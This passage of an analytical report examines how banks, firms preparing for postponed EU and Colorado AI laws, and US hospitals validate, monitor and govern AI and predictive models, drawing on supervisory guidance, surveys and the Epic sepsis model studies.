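The new guidance still counts a machine-learning system that scores loan applicants as a model, but it excludes a chatbot that explains the decision to them because the agencies consider generative AI and agents too new and too changeable. They left banks to choose suitable controls through their own risk management and said they would soon ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. The request had apparently not appeared by early December.

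PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a June Reuters report that examiners had begun asking banks about AI in routine examinations. By October, three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese technology and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026).

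On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for these conversations. OCC (2026) calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent presidential order, but the term refers to the ordinary tools that banks already use. The framework has sixteen components, from permitted uses to internal audit, and bases the strength of controls on the damage a failure could do. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may therefore need tighter control than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that some principles of model validation may carry over, with the frequency and independence of checks adapted to systems that change often and give different answers to the same question.

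The framework creates no obligations for banks. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC does not even expect banks to assess themselves against it. Still, I doubt many compliance officers will ignore a published list of what examiners may ask. But preparing answers takes little effort, and a bank may do no more than that if a poor answer has no consequences. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports a related complaint from the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat, who wants to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks.

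### British rules and the 2026 survey

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published its own model risk principles for banks, SS1/23, in 2023. They took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the damage from a weak model. A named senior manager takes overall responsibility.

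Unlike the American agencies, the PRA has not excluded generative AI. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) describes the British approach as technology-neutral and reports that banks and insurers at roundtables in late 2025 saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules. The firms' view is weak evidence that the principles work, since firms would probably prefer familiar rules even if those rules did not prevent harm.

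The best figures on what financial firms do come from a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct towards customers. The fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), appeared on 26 October. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded used AI, and that 105 firms completed the full questionnaire, which covered agents.

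| Among the 105 firms | Share |
|---|---|
| Have deployed AI agents | 80% |
| Use agents to support decisions | 80% |
| Let agents act within predefined rules | 46% |
| Let agents act, with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Let agents act with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Have firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards | 94% |
| Monitor AI systems continuously | About half |
| Review AI systems periodically | About half |

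The survey was voluntary (Berchem, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), so it has the same selection problem as the company surveys. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of the 118 respondents to the 2024 edition used AI, but the regulators caution against comparing editions directly because both the respondents and the questions changed.

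Financial firms seem to limit the risk from agents mainly by giving the agents little freedom. Only about two of the 105 firms had broadly autonomous agents, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as trading or making payments. A firm has less need for continuous monitoring if its agents only make suggestions to staff and the staff check them.

### Signs of box-ticking

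If half of the firms monitor their systems continuously and 94% have a policy, at least 44% have a policy without continuous monitoring. EY's American poll found a similar gap between policies and controls. The British firms were answering their own regulators, so the true share that monitors is unlikely to be much higher than half and may be lower.

Some of these firms may have good reasons, since the most common agents are enterprise productivity and coding tools, and a bank might sensibly spend its validators' time on credit models instead. The American definition of a model also fits such tools poorly, because it requires a quantitative output and chatbots produce text. A survey that groups all AI together can therefore show patchy monitoring even if every bank validates its credit models properly.

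In October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services* (2026), a set of examples of good and poor practice from its supervisory work, industry contacts and testing programmes. Wraight's *Data Quality for AI Governance* (2026) summarises the conclusion as governance lagging behind deployment, with weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring. In the 2024 survey, however, 84% of firms reported having an accountable person for AI, according to Lewis Silkin's *FCA and Bank of England release insights on use of AI* (2024). Accountability could still be unclear if that person does not know which systems the firm runs. The FCA did not choose its examples at random, so they cannot show how common the problem is.

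A model can pass a bank's formal validation and still be wrong. In January 2012, nine months after SR 11-7 appeared, JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a new way of measuring the risk in a portfolio of credit derivatives. Staff ran the calculation by copying and pasting between spreadsheets, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the risk look smaller. The bank lost about $6 billion on the portfolio that year. The model helped to hide how dangerous the trades were, though it didn't cause them. JPMorgan's own inquiry found that the reviewers had required only limited testing against past results. Because the bank had a validation team and an approval procedure, a survey of adoption would not have revealed the problem.

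Vendor products make effective challenge harder. In the British survey, third parties supplied 39% of AI systems but 53% of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. About a third of firms named limited transparency as an obstacle to using external systems. A validator can test such a system's answers but may be unable to examine its design or training data, so even careful validation could miss a flaw that the vendor knows about.

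### Large banks and small ones

Part of the case for lighter rules at small banks is that they learn less from validation and spend a larger share of their profit on it. A small bank that uses the same loan model for 300 borrowers might expect nine defaults and see twelve, an excess of about a third, much like the larger bank's. Even if the model were accurate, twelve or more defaults would occur by chance about one time in five, so the validator can conclude almost nothing. A validation team that costs $1 million a year would take a fifth of the profit of a bank that earns $5 million and a thousandth of the profit of one that earns $1 billion.

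Some indirect evidence suggests that small banks nevertheless adopted practices designed for large ones. In 2025 the OCC told community banks that its guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require" annual validation, probably because some small banks or examiners had read it that way. Small banks may have been imitating large ones, but the same result could have come from examiners who had worked at large banks and expected the same practices everywhere, or from consultants who sold every client the same manual.

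State agencies may now have more influence on small banks. They supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). State attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, which excluded AI agents from their guidance (Pape, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, 2026).

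### Whether supervision explains the lead

People in AI governance often cite banks as the sector to learn from. Banks' lead is clearest for traditional models, for which they have separate validation teams and years of records, and much less clear for newer AI. British financial firms are no more likely to have a policy than the large American companies in EY's poll, although the samples differ. The interview studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found improvised fairness testing in finance as well.

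Even for traditional models, supervision is only one of several possible explanations for banks' validation practices. Large banks can afford specialists, and they had long experience before SR 11-7 was issued in 2011. The OCC had already issued guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on validation in 2000. SR 11-7 states that it draws on "supervisory and industry experience", so some of it probably described what the better banks already did. If so, good practice at those banks was partly a cause of the guidance.

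Banks also lose their own money when a credit model is wrong. A bank whose model underestimates defaults sees the losses within a year or two, while an employer whose hiring tool rejects good candidates may never notice. Banks therefore have a reason to test predictions against outcomes even without supervision. They have less reason to pay a second team to challenge a profitable model, or to document it for outsiders. I think supervision accounts for much of the independent review and documentation but less of the testing, though I am inferring this from incentives, not from measured effects.

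The FDIC adopted SR 11-7 in June 2017, six years after the other agencies. A researcher with access to examination records could estimate the guidance's effect by comparing similar-sized banks under different supervisors during that gap. If banks under the FDIC set up validation teams just as fast as the others, the guidance itself probably mattered little, unless those banks were preparing early because they expected it to apply to them too.

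The other test is whether banks keep reviewing their models as often after the 2026 revision, which removed the annual minimum for all banks and set somewhat different expectations for those above and below $30 billion in assets. If most still review their credit models every year, habit and self-interest are probably enough to sustain the practice once it exists. If reviews become rarer, especially for models whose errors harm customers, then the practice depended largely on examiners. International banks would be poor subjects for this test because those that also follow SS1/23 in Britain may find it easier to keep one standard everywhere.

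## Companies preparing for AI laws that were postponed

American bank supervisors loosened a requirement that banks had followed for fifteen years. The European Union and Colorado postponed their main rules for deployers before the rules took effect. Both had set their first deadlines about two years ahead, which gave companies time to prepare. How companies used that time helps show whether a law changes practice before it takes effect, and what a company risks by preparing early.

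### What the two laws asked of deployers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems used in hiring, education and credit assessment, and AI built into products such as medical devices. *Article 26*, as published by the European Commission, requires an employer that uses software to rank job applicants to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The employer must also monitor the software, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and make sure any input data the employer controls is relevant and representative. If the employer has reason to think the software presents a risk, it must stop using the software and inform the developer and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses the system. Banks can meet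 the monitoring duty by following existing EU rules on financial firms' internal governance.

Public bodies and some private deployers, such as lenders that score credit, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. A separate article on "AI literacy" concerns how well staff understand AI, and it applies to all developers and deployers, whatever the risk level of their systems.

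Colorado's 2024 act required deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law presumed that a deployer had taken such care if it ran a risk management programme, completed an impact assessment and reviewed each system every year. To qualify, it also had to notify people about important decisions, let them correct their data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. HR Dive reports that deployers had to repeat the impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a modification.

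The act also offered a defence to companies that followed a recognised risk management framework and took steps to find and correct violations. A company could therefore have had a legal reason to adopt a voluntary standard.

### How the deadlines moved

The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as the digital omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025. The proposal would have linked the deadline for high-risk systems to the availability of technical standards, according to Foxxe Labs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027*. The Parliament and the member states reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to ITcko's *EU AI Omnibus*, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), sets fixed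 deadlines rather than linking them to standards. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the deadline it replaced.

In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, as Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado's Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* recounts. Lawmakers could not agree on changes in their regular 2025 session, and in a special session that August they agreed only to delay the act from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Colorado Legislative Council Staff, *SB 25B-004*, 2025). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the AI developer xAI sued in April 2026 and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Polis signed a replacement act on 14 May.

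The new law has no duty of care and requires neither risk management programmes nor impact assessments (Duball, in *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*). *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) requires deployers to tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job or a loan. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the system's role within 30 days and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and consider the relevant evidence rather than default to the system's output.

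| Duty | First deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: staff AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | Applies, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| EU: high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | Due on 2 December 2027 |
| EU: high-risk AI inside regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Due on 2 August 2028 |
| Colorado: risk programmes and impact assessments | 1 February 2026 | Gone; never took effect |
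| Colorado: notices and human review | 1 February 2026 | Revised version due on 1 January 2027 |

Colorado's January date still stood on 20 November, when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) described it as the start of real compliance. The xAI litigation was continuing in October, according to *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026).

Several duties in the EU AI Act were not postponed. Its bans on certain harmful uses have applied since February 2025, and since 2 December 2026 they have included generating intimate images of real people without their consent. Deployers have had to disclose deepfakes since August 2026. The literacy duty also remains, but the omnibus weakened it. Organisations originally had to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, but now they must "take measures to support" it and need not guarantee any specific level. No one could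 enforce the literacy duty for its first 18 months, because national authorities gained enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can start only where a country has set up its authority.

Delay may spread from one legislature to another. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the creation of the committee behind Colorado's rewrite to a wider worry about overregulation, and cites the EU's May agreement as one sign of that worry. The agreement came only a week before Polis signed the new law, so it cannot have prompted the committee, but the Commission's proposal the previous November could have.

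### How far companies had prepared

PwC Ireland's *Responsible AI* (2026) appeared on 5 May 2026, two days before the EU deal and three months before the old deadline. In its survey, 14% of Irish organisations said they were fully prepared for the AI Act, 70% partially prepared, 9% minimally prepared and 7% not prepared. "Partially prepared" could describe a company that had only listed its AI systems or one that had a single document left to finish. The most common obstacle was limited expertise or capacity (53%), followed by budgets or resources (37%) and unclear requirements (30%).

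PwC Ireland does not give the survey's sample size or dates. A small sample can produce only certain whole percentages. The Irish percentages it published all fit a sample of 57, and nearly all fit a sample of 43, so the survey probably had about that many respondents. Even if they were a random sample, the 70% figure would have a margin of error of 12 to 14 percentage points.

When PwC ran its survey, staff training was the main duty in the Act that already applied to ordinary deployers, though nobody could enforce it. Only 14% of Irish respondents rated their organisation very effective at training, compared with 49% in the United States, which had no comparable national law. The duty may have had little effect, but the Americans may also have rated themselves more generously, since they gave higher ratings on all eight governance practices in the comparison.

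The answers about specific controls for AI agents are more informative. Irish organisations were more likely than American ones to keep a human in the loop (72% against 52%) and less likely to have evaluation and testing capabilities (37% against 52%). The AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to arrange human oversight, but it places most of the testing on developers. Preparation for the Act would explain this pattern, although a general preference for caution could also produce it.

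In McKinsey's survey on AI trust, 43% of respondents named the AI Act as an influence. This is another sign of early effects, because they answered when the high-risk duties were still months away and the Commission had already proposed to delay them. It agrees with the interview studies in which staff used coming laws to argue for budgets. However, the survey does not show what the companies did, and some respondents may have been thinking of the Act's bans or its literacy duty, which already applied.

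IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article from before the delay, argues that companies had often prepared a general policy with little evidence behind it. Most mid-sized companies had rules on how long to keep records, for example, but often could not prove that the rules covered a particular AI system or that anyone knew how to retrieve its logs. Teams would also point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, although the law calls for people with the authority and training to step in.

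Some companies evidently prepared for Colorado's 2024 act as well. In *Colorado Replaced Its AI Law*, Tech Jacks Solutions told companies that a compliance programme built for that act was now "over-engineered". It did not estimate how many companies had such a programme, or how many had completed an impact assessment before the legislature dropped the requirement.

It is harder to tell whether the delays slowed companies down. PwC Ireland's survey predates the final EU law and asked about preparation only once. The National Law Review warned companies in the summer against treating the omnibus as a broad pause, which suggests that some advisers expected clients to relax but doesn't show that any did. Asking the same companies about their budgets and staff before May 2026 and a year later would give a better answer. It would be cheaper to count advertisements for AI compliance jobs in Europe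 and compare the trend with that in countries where no deadline moved.

### Preparing now or waiting

A company that thinks only of its own costs will compare the cost of preparing now with the average cost of waiting. Suppose it can prepare now for €100,000, or wait and do the same work in a hurry for €150,000, and will need the work only if the law arrives on time, keeps its form and has an authority that enforces it. If each of these has an independent 80% chance, the chance of all three is 51%, and waiting costs €77,000 on average. If each has a 90% chance, the combined chance is 73% and waiting costs €109,000 on average. Preparing now is cheaper only when the combined chance is above two in three, so modest doubts about each condition can make waiting cheaper.

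None of the three conditions held for Colorado's 2024 act. Companies that prepared for the EU deadline fared better, because the omnibus left the main duties for deployers of high-risk systems largely intact. Their work should still count when those duties take effect in December 2027, though they paid for it 16 months before they had to.

Enforcement of Colorado's new law may also be light at first. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, on the assumption that it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time post. If a violation can be corrected, the attorney general must normally give the company 60 days to do so before suing. But the attorney general can skip this period if the violation was knowing or repeated, so a company that plans to do nothing until a notice arrives is taking a risk.

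The EU law gives companies another reason to wait. If a system is already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly. The omnibus postponed that date, giving vendors 16 more months to launch hiring or credit tools that may stay outside the rules. The exemption also covers later copies of the same model. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. Vendors update AI software often, so how much the exemption matters will depend on what counts as a significant change.

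Companies can reduce the risk of wasted work by starting with what every likely version of a law would require. The new Colorado law requires no governance programme, but Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* still suggests an inventory of AI systems, because a company cannot notify people about a system it does not know it has. An impact assessment written to match Colorado's 2024 law is more likely to lose its value. In Ireland, only 30% of PwC's respondents rated their organisation very effective at tracking its uses of AI, which suggests that many had not finished an inventory.

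### Whether the delays were justified

The EU's main argument for delay is that public bodies were late. The omnibus cites missing standards and national authorities that had not yet been set up. A developer that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law, but without a standard it has to guess whether it complies. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were also still drafts in July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, so some deployers could not be sure whether the duties covered them.

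This argument is stronger for developers than for deployers. An employer doesn't need a technical standard to appoint a trained overseer or keep logs for six months. But it does need good instructions from the developer, whose duty to provide them was postponed to the same date. The EU could have kept the simplest deployer duties on schedule and postponed the rest, though deployers would then have had to oversee some poorly documented systems.

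Cost was the main concern in Colorado. Polis feared that the 2024 act would be expensive for businesses and for state and local governments, according to Akin's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Small companies have a stronger complaint than large ones, because a firm with one hiring tool has to understand the same law as a firm with fifty. This is a reason to exempt small firms or simplify their duties, which a delay of a few months does not do.

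Colorado's rewrite substantially changed the law's requirements as well as its date. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objects that the new law removes important safety and testing requirements. A rejected applicant may now learn that software played a part in the decision, but the state no longer requires the employer to check whether the software discriminates. Existing discrimination laws still apply.

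Postponing a law also penalises the companies that prepared for it. In the example above, the company that prepared early spent €100,000 while its competitor spent nothing, and its managers will remember this next time. Suppose they had given each of the three conditions a 90% chance but now give the new date only a 70% chance of holding. The combined chance falls from 73% to 57%, and the average cost of waiting drops to €85,000. This is less than the €100,000 cost of preparing, so the company now waits. By contrast, many Ontario hospitals started using the surgical checklist months before a reporting deadline that held.

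Successful requests for delay also encourage further ones. In October 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce asked Colorado for at least twelve months between its final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general's office had kept the January date but said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber objected that such a statement is not binding and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber has an obvious interest in delay, but it is right that companies cannot fully prepare for rules that may become final only days before they apply. Employers in Illinois have a similar problem. State law already requires them to give notice of AI use, but in June the state postponed the rules on how to do so, the Washington Legal Foundation reports.

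Under the omnibus, the Commission is to have standards and guidance ready in time to avoid further delays. If they are late again in 2027, the argument for the first postponement will also apply to a second, and companies know this. Colorado should produce evidence on enforcement sooner than most places, because from January 2028 its attorney general must report annually how many cases the office has brought and how many companies failed to correct a violation in the time allowed.

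## Hospitals' checks on predictive models

Hospitals have the best adoption data in this field. The American Hospital Association (AHA) surveys every hospital in the United States each year, and in 2023 and 2024 it asked those using predictive models how many of the models they had tested on their own patients. The answers show how far the practice has spread inside each hospital, whereas most surveys record only whether an organisation has a practice.

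### Why a hospital has to test on its own patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American vendor of electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients of the University of Michigan's health system, who had 38,455 hospital stays between them. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

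The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. The Michigan team found 0.63, whereas Epic's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and Epic disputed the study (Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Only 12% of its alerts were correct, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. These rates imply that the model caught about 900 cases, missed about 1,800 and raised about 6,500 false alarms.

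Part of the gap came from Epic's definition of sepsis, which relied on billing codes. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the Michigan research team accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but calls that definition imprecise. The gap also arose because the Michigan researchers discarded alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. The model used antibiotics as an input, so a high score sometimes only reflected a doctor's existing suspicion. A vendor's figure can therefore be correct but still be a poor guide to whether the alerts will help.

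Patients also differ between hospitals. The Epic sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's scores in outside tests ranged from 0.47, which is worse than chance, to 0.83.

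A model with the same error rates in two hospitals can be useful in one and a nuisance in the other, because the share of its alerts that are correct depends on how common the condition is. For example, a model might catch 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flag 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 7% of patients develop sepsis, it would produce 42 correct alerts and 93 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 31% of its alerts would be correct. In a hospital where 2% develop sepsis, it would produce 12 correct alerts and 98 false ones, so only 11% of its alerts would be correct.

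Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four health systems on 227,091 patient encounters. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version at the same sites. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37, so Michigan would have caught fewer cases with Emory's threshold. Michigan also had no reliable score for 30% of its sepsis cases, because those patients met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available. The paper recommends that every hospital validate the model locally.

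The 2021 test was in effect an incident, a widely reported failure of a product that many hospitals used. It seems to have changed the product more than hospitals' behaviour. The second version addressed the main criticisms, and by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. The University of Michigan relied on the first version for alerts until around November 2024, more than three years after its own researchers published the poor results. It may have had good reason, since a weak alarm can be better than none. The national surveys cover whether hospitals test their models, but not whether they act on the results.

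### What the surveys measure

The AHA sends its information technology survey to each hospital's chief executive, who passes it to whoever knows most about the subject, typically the chief information officer. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, September 2025) is the main analysis. It is a brief from the federal office for health information technology, which funds the survey. The survey received responses from 2,547 hospitals (58%) in 2023 and 2,253 (51%) in 2024. Both counts exclude federal hospitals and those that don't provide general acute care.

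Unlike the consulting firms' polls, this survey starts from a complete list of hospitals, so researchers can see which ones did not respond. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) reports that non-respondents were more often small, rural and outside a hospital group. Analysts therefore give extra weight to respondents that resemble them. Like McKinsey's weighting by country, this cannot correct for enthusiasts being more willing to respond.

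The share of hospitals using predictive AI in their records system rose from 66% to 71%. Predictive AI here includes both machine learning and older statistical scores. The survey asked hospitals using it what share of their models they had evaluated with their own data, with answers ranging from "all" to "none". Its examples were sensitivity as a measure of accuracy and equal false-alarm rates across races as a test for bias.

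| Share of AI-using hospitals | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Checked any model for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Checked all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Checked any model for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Checked all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored any model after introducing it | Not asked | 79% |
| Monitored all or most models after introducing them | Not asked | 58% |

### From some models to most

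Hardly any hospitals began checking models for the first time between the two surveys. The rises of one and two percentage points in the share that checked any model could be due to chance. Checking grew because hospitals that already checked some of their models extended the practice to most of them. Implementation scientists would call this an increase in penetration rather than adoption. If "all or most" means 85% of a hospital's models on average and "some or few" means 25%, the average AI-using hospital checked about 45% of its models for bias in 2023 and 53% in 2024.

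A hospital's first evaluation of a predictive model is expensive because the hospital has to extract the data, find a statistician and decide who reviews the result. Later evaluations cost less because the hospital can reuse these arrangements, so the practice can spread internally for reasons that have little to do with why it started. If the set-up costs $200,000 and each evaluation another $10,000, a hospital group with 40 models pays $15,000 per model, while a lone hospital with four models pays $60,000 per model.

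The increase is more impressive because hospitals were adding new uses at the same time. Among hospitals using AI, the share applying predictive models to billing rose from 36% to 61%, and to scheduling from 51% to 67%. In 2023, hospitals that used models for billing were less likely to report local evaluation than those that used them to predict inpatients' risks, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Adding many lightly checked billing tools would have lowered the share of hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models.

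However, many respondents answered "don't know" in 2024: 15% about accuracy, 21% about bias and 18% about monitoring. The published percentages appear to include these hospitals in the total, which leaves only about 3% to 5% that said they had evaluated no models. The true share that checked at least one model for bias could therefore be from 74% to 95%, and a one-point change is negligible compared with that range.

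The choice of respondent probably explains many of the "don't know" answers. 66% of hospitals said a special committee for predictive AI was accountable for evaluating models, 60% named department leaders, and only 41% named IT staff, so a chief information officer may not know what the committee tested. Other respondents may have answered "don't know" to avoid admitting that nobody had tested anything. Chang and colleagues do not report how many gave this answer in 2023, so some of the growth could come from better-informed respondents.

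Hospital groups also complicate the figures, because one policy written for 20 hospitals can appear in the survey as 20 decisions. In samples of about 1,600 hospitals using AI, a rise of more than about three points would normally be too large to be due to chance. If hospitals answered in identical blocks of ten, that threshold would be about ten points. The thirteen-point rise for bias would still be clear, but the eight-point rise for accuracy would not. Figures from for-profit hospitals suggest that such blocks exist. In 2023, 85% of those using AI checked all or most models for accuracy, and 85% did so for bias. In 2024, both figures were 83%. These matches would be an odd coincidence unless a few chains had given the same answers for all their hospitals.

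Nobody verifies what an evaluation consisted of. MedTech Dive notes that enthusiasm for AI and worry about bias could have led hospitals to overstate their checks. Earlier interviews give some reason to think they did. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, spoke to 13 academic medical centres and describes the results in Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025). Some had a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool, while others left the decision to one person. Only four said they considered equity in their governance. The sample is small, but academic centres are among the best-resourced hospitals, and one would expect them to do better than the 73% in the 2023 survey.

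### Two sets of figures from one survey

The most widely quoted figures are lower than those in the federal brief. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025) summarises a January 2025 *Health Affairs* study by Nong and colleagues as showing that fewer than half of hospitals evaluated their tools for bias. The study's figures were 61% for accuracy and 44% for bias, while Chang and colleagues report 80% and 73% from the same 2023 survey.

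The two studies almost certainly counted different things. Huang and colleagues also analysed the 2023 answers and found that 62.6% of hospitals had evaluated all or most models for accuracy and 45% for bias. These figures are so close to Nong's that Nong's team probably used the same strict criterion, with a slightly different sample or weighting. This interpretation fits the study's conclusion, quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2025), that fewer than half of hospitals "systematically evaluated models for bias".

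Most hospitals that use AI reported evaluating at least a few of their models for bias. MedTech Dive quotes the researchers as saying that 56% of AI-using hospitals "did not report evaluating their deployed models for bias", but about half of that group, 29% of all AI users, had evaluated some or a few models. Only about 27% reported no check or did not know. The stricter measure, which leaves out hospitals that checked only some or a few models, is still more useful for patients, because a hospital that has tested its sepsis model may be double-booking appointments with a model it has never examined.

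The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes such a problem in scheduling software that clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco examined. The software, part of their records system, used characteristics such as ethnicity, financial class and body mass index to predict which patients would miss appointments, and double-booked those patients. If both patients came, each got less time with the clinician. The health system decided against double-booking and instead offered flexible times, telehealth visits and help with transport or childcare. The tool could have passed a test of accuracy alone, because its predictions might well have been right.

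### Hospital groups and independent hospitals

Checking grew very unevenly. Chang and colleagues break the results down by type of hospital, apparently using the all-or-most measure, since the totals match.

| AI-using hospitals | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 41% | 52% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 45% | 61% |
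| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% |
| Member of a hospital group | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% |
| Epic records system | 69% | 80% | 45% | 64% |
| Other records systems | 53% | 52% | 42% | 45% |

Hospital size made little difference in 2023 and somewhat more in 2024, while group membership mattered a great deal in both years. The fall among independent hospitals, from 44% to 41%, is weak evidence that they became less careful, because only about 170 of them used AI in the 2024 sample, which gives a margin of error of more than seven points. New users may also have lowered the average. The share of independent hospitals using predictive AI rose from 31% to 37%, and if only a quarter of the new users had checked most of their models, that alone would explain the fall. The share of all independent hospitals that used AI and checked most of it for accuracy rose slightly, from about 14% to 15%.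 Among hospitals in groups, it rose from 53% to 65%.

Evaluation also became more common among Epic's customers than at other hospitals. Epic may make evaluation easier, but its customers may also be richer or more likely to belong to large groups. The federal brief doesn't separate these explanations. Nong's team found that local evaluation was more common at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that had developed their own models, presumably because building and testing a model take similar skills.

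Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure a model's performance precisely, a problem that money does not solve. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 stays a year, of which 30 involve sepsis, and the model catches 18. The share of sepsis cases the model catches in the long run could plausibly be anything from 41% to 77%. If six of the 30 patients are Black and the model catches three of them, the range for Black patients is 12% to 88%. Such a hospital can carry out a bias test correctly and learn almost nothing from it. A small bank has a similar problem when it validates a loan model on a dozen defaults.

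Twenty similar hospitals that pooled their records would have about 120 Black patients with sepsis, enough to estimate the rate to within nine percentage points. An average over twenty hospitals can hide one where the model fails, but it would still be better than no test. Nong points out in the Tradeoffs interview that hospitals with few resources have two bad choices, to use tools they cannot validate or to go without. She suggests helping them with a programme modelled on the regional extension centres, which the federal government set up to help such hospitals introduce electronic records.

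### Generative AI arrives faster than the checks

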